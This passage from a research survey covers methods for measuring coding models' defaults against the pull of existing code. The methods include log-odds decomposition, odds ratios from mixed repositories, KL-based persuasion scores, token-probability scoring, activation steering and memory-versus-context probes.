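*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models the effect of a prompt on a language model this way. The first term on the right is the model's starting preference, and examples in the prompt supply the evidence. The paper's experiments used questions about personality and sentiment, so the assumption that the terms add still needs to be tested on code.

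If it holds, let *d* be the log-odds of the default option when the code is neutral, and let *c* be the pull of the existing code. The log-odds of the default option are then *d* + *c* when the code supports it and *d* − *c* when the same amount of code opposes it. Call these two results *L*₊ and *L*₋. Then

*d* = (*L*₊ + *L*₋) / 2 and *c* = (*L*₊ − *L*₋) / 2

A single direction gives one equation with two unknowns, so it cannot separate the default from the code.

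The method becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. In the task manager, 359 of 360 runs followed the default when there were no endpoints, and 1 of 360 did when all the endpoints opposed it, so the log-odds of the default were +5.9 and −5.9. Taken literally, these figures make *c* 11.8, twice *d*. But each figure depends on a single exceptional run, without which the log-odds would be infinite.

A common fix for a zero count is to add half a run to each count, which gives log-odds of −3.4 for 0 of 15 runs and −4.8 for 0 of 60. Those values differ only because one experiment had more runs. Mixed repositories give more useful results because agents often choose each option some of the time.

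### An example from the mixed repositories

Of the six options that Zhu and colleagues added to the task files in their mixed repositories, only the dictionary lookup matched the default. With one supporting task file, agents used the dictionary in 27 of 60 runs and the other five options in 47 of 299. The odds ratio is

(27/33) / (47/252) ≈ 4.4

With two supporting files, the counts were 43 of 60 and 132 of 300, and the odds ratio was about 3.2. A standard 95% interval for the first ratio runs from about 2.4 to 8.0. Agents seem to need less precedent to adopt an option they already favour.

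Comparing the dictionary with each of the other options separately weakens that conclusion.

| Option compared with the dictionary | Odds ratio with one file | Odds ratio with two files |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| String IDs | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| `projectId` | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Envelope | No finite value | 35 |
| `is_completed` | No finite value | 149 |
| Raising `NotFound` | 1.0 | 1.1 |

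A ratio above 1 means agents adopted the dictionary more readily. Raising `NotFound` opposed the default, but its counts were almost the same as the dictionary's, at 27 and 42 of 60. With two files, agents adopted string IDs more often than the dictionary, even though strings also opposed the default. Most of the pooled difference comes from the envelope and `is_completed`, which agents almost never adopted in these conditions.

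The six choices differ in ways unrelated to the default. For example, a wrapper around a whole response may be harder to copy from one file than a different way of raising an error. The interval of 2.4 to 8.0 does not account for these differences, because it is based on treating the five opposing options as one uniform group. Only one option matched the default, so the comparison would be weak even with thousands of runs.

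Testing each choice in both directions removes the problem, because it compares each choice with itself. For priority labels, the reverse repository would have an `if` and `elif` chain in one task file and the dictionary everywhere else. The chain must be in the file that previously held the dictionary, so that its position has the same effect in both repositories.

Suppose agents then used the chain in 12 of 60 runs and the dictionary in 48. The log-odds of the dictionary would be ln(48/12) = 1.39 in this repository and ln(27/33) = −0.20 in the original one. That gives *d* = 0.59 and *c* = 0.79, so the default would still matter, but less than the code. If agents instead used the chain in 27 runs, *d* would be zero, and the mixed repositories would provide no evidence of a remaining default. Zhu and colleagues did not run this reversed mixture.

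### Measures based on output probabilities

Counting choices misses small effects. If one handler raises the probability of a string ID from 2% to 20%, most runs will still return numbers. If the model's token probabilities are available, the team can measure the effect more finely by stopping the output just after `"id":` and reading the probability that the next token begins `task.id` or `str(task.id)`.

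Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for this kind of comparison. The persuasion score measures how much a context *c* changes the probabilities of the possible answers *a* to a question *q*:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln[*P*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *P*(*a* | *q*)], summed over every *a*

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

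χ(*q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × ψ(*c*, *q*), summed over every *c*

This equals the mutual information between context and answer if *P*(*a* | *q*) is the average answer probability over the same contexts.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model returns a string with probability 0.9 when the existing handlers return strings and 0.1 when they return numbers. If both kinds of repository are equally common, the average is 0.5. Each context then has a persuasion score of

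0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

so susceptibility is also 0.37. The maximum for two answers is ln 2, or about 0.69, which the model would reach if the handlers fully determined its choice.

The two contexts have the same persuasion score even though they push in opposite directions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a score with a direction. Its basic form is the probability of a chosen target answer with the context minus the probability of that answer without the context. If string handlers raise the probability of a string from 0.05 to 0.45, the score is 0.40, although a number is still the most likely output. This score is more useful than the persuasion score for comparing a rule with an example, because a cue can change a model's choice in the wrong direction.

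Both papers tested their scores on questions with short answers, such as a country's official language. Du and colleagues found that context influenced their models less when it was about entities the models had often seen in training. If code follows a similar pattern, documentation would influence calls to a familiar library less than calls to an obscure one.

### Probability measures applied to code

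*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to measure the preference for Python in ten open code models. The score is the total probability of tokens that typically begin code in another language, such as `fn` in Rust, minus the total probability of Python tokens such as `def`. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model prefers Python.

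The main prompts contained a short example function followed by a comment naming the language. The score differed by about 1.6 between prompts marked as Rust, C# or PHP and prompts marked as Python. With naturally occurring programs, the difference fell to about 0.01, because most of those prompts ended where a language keyword was unlikely to come next.

The 1.6 that Kumar and colleagues describe as a large language preference mostly measures how strongly the models respond to the language comment, so it is closer to the strength of an instruction than to a default. Prompts with no language comment test the default better. On those prompts, the five base models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 comparisons, with average scores from −0.39 to +0.08. These scores may still understate the default, because a model answering "Write a function that adds two numbers" may begin with a line break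 or a sentence rather than with code.

Longer options are also harder to score, because a team has to combine the probabilities of several tokens into one number. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed lines of Java. The models had largely open training data, so the researchers could estimate which version each model had seen.

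When StarCoder2-7B had seen only the buggy version, the method determined which version it appeared to prefer.

| How the token probabilities were combined | Pairs in which the fixed line scored better |
|---|---|
| Lowest probability of any token | 78% |
| Perplexity (average surprise per token) | 44% |
| Average probability | 38% |

The models also generated the buggy line much more often than the fixed one, whichever version they had seen. One option can therefore score higher even though the model usually writes the other. A team should choose its scoring method in advance and check it against code the model writes.

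These measures also require likelihoods that companies often do not provide. *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares the likelihood of paired wordings in Chinese and English, excludes closed models that do not provide stable likelihoods for whole sequences. For agents built on such models, repeated runs are the practical method.

### Steering a model's internal activations

With an open model, researchers can also change the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Activation steering usually starts with two sets of prompts, such as requests for PyTorch and requests for TensorFlow. The researchers average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get a vector *v*. They then add a multiple of it to the model's activations *h* as it writes:

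*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A larger α pushes the model harder towards one option.

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tried this on three open models and five pairs of languages or libraries. With neutral prompts, the models mostly used common options such as Python and NumPy. Steering moved many outputs to the other option and often worked even when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite. Common options were easier to induce than rare ones such as CuPy, a version of NumPy for graphics processors. This fits the idea that steering has to overcome a default, but the vectors for rare libraries may also have been less accurate.

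Rahman and colleagues used a model to classify each output by language or library, but did not test whether the code worked. Their strongest interventions made outputs repetitive or incomplete, so a high steering rate can include code that nobody would use.

Researchers could also use steering to measure a default and an instruction in the same unit. They would find the steering strength α at which half the outputs switch away from the default, then repeat the test with a written request for the default option. The extra α needed would measure the strength of the request. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering and examples had additive effects on log-odds in their tasks, which supports the idea. Rahman and colleagues did not report such thresholds.

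The length of *v* differs between choices and layers, so the same α can be a small push in one case and a large one in another. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), which steers models towards secure code, reduces this problem by dividing the vector by the standard deviation of the activations. An α of 2 then shifts the activations by about two standard deviations.

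Kumar and colleagues had much less success with steering, which made another language's syntax the most likely next token in only 9 of 45 cases. Their test was harder in some respects, because the prompts were explicitly marked as Python and the researchers steered only the parts of the model that an earlier search had selected. The search results also depended on how many parts the search could keep. It found a group that beat random groups of the same size in 1 of 15 cases when it could keep 12 parts, and in 6 of 15 when it could keep 40.

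### Detecting whether a model uses memory or context

Other experiments try to tell from a model's activations whether it is relying on memory or on its context. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama 3 models by telling them that a Python function or operator they had just used no longer existed. The models mostly kept using it. The paper then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer would follow memory or the context.

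A probe trained on factual questions predicted the source in code tasks with up to 80.65% accuracy, in the best layer of the largest model. In most layers, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. When Bae and colleagues steered the models towards the context on code tasks, they changed only 6% to 24% of the answers that had not followed it, so the signal that distinguishes the two sources is much easier to detect than to use for control.

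Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) had better results with factual questions in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They trained models to follow or ignore a context on request and found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. The same direction worked in versions of the models without that training. If coding models have a similar direction, researchers could use it to compare how strongly an agent relies on existing code across different conventions.

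*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, favoured the context in one conflict and memory in another that was only slightly different. An internal measure that works for ID formats may therefore fail for error handling, so researchers would have to check it against the code the model writes for each convention.
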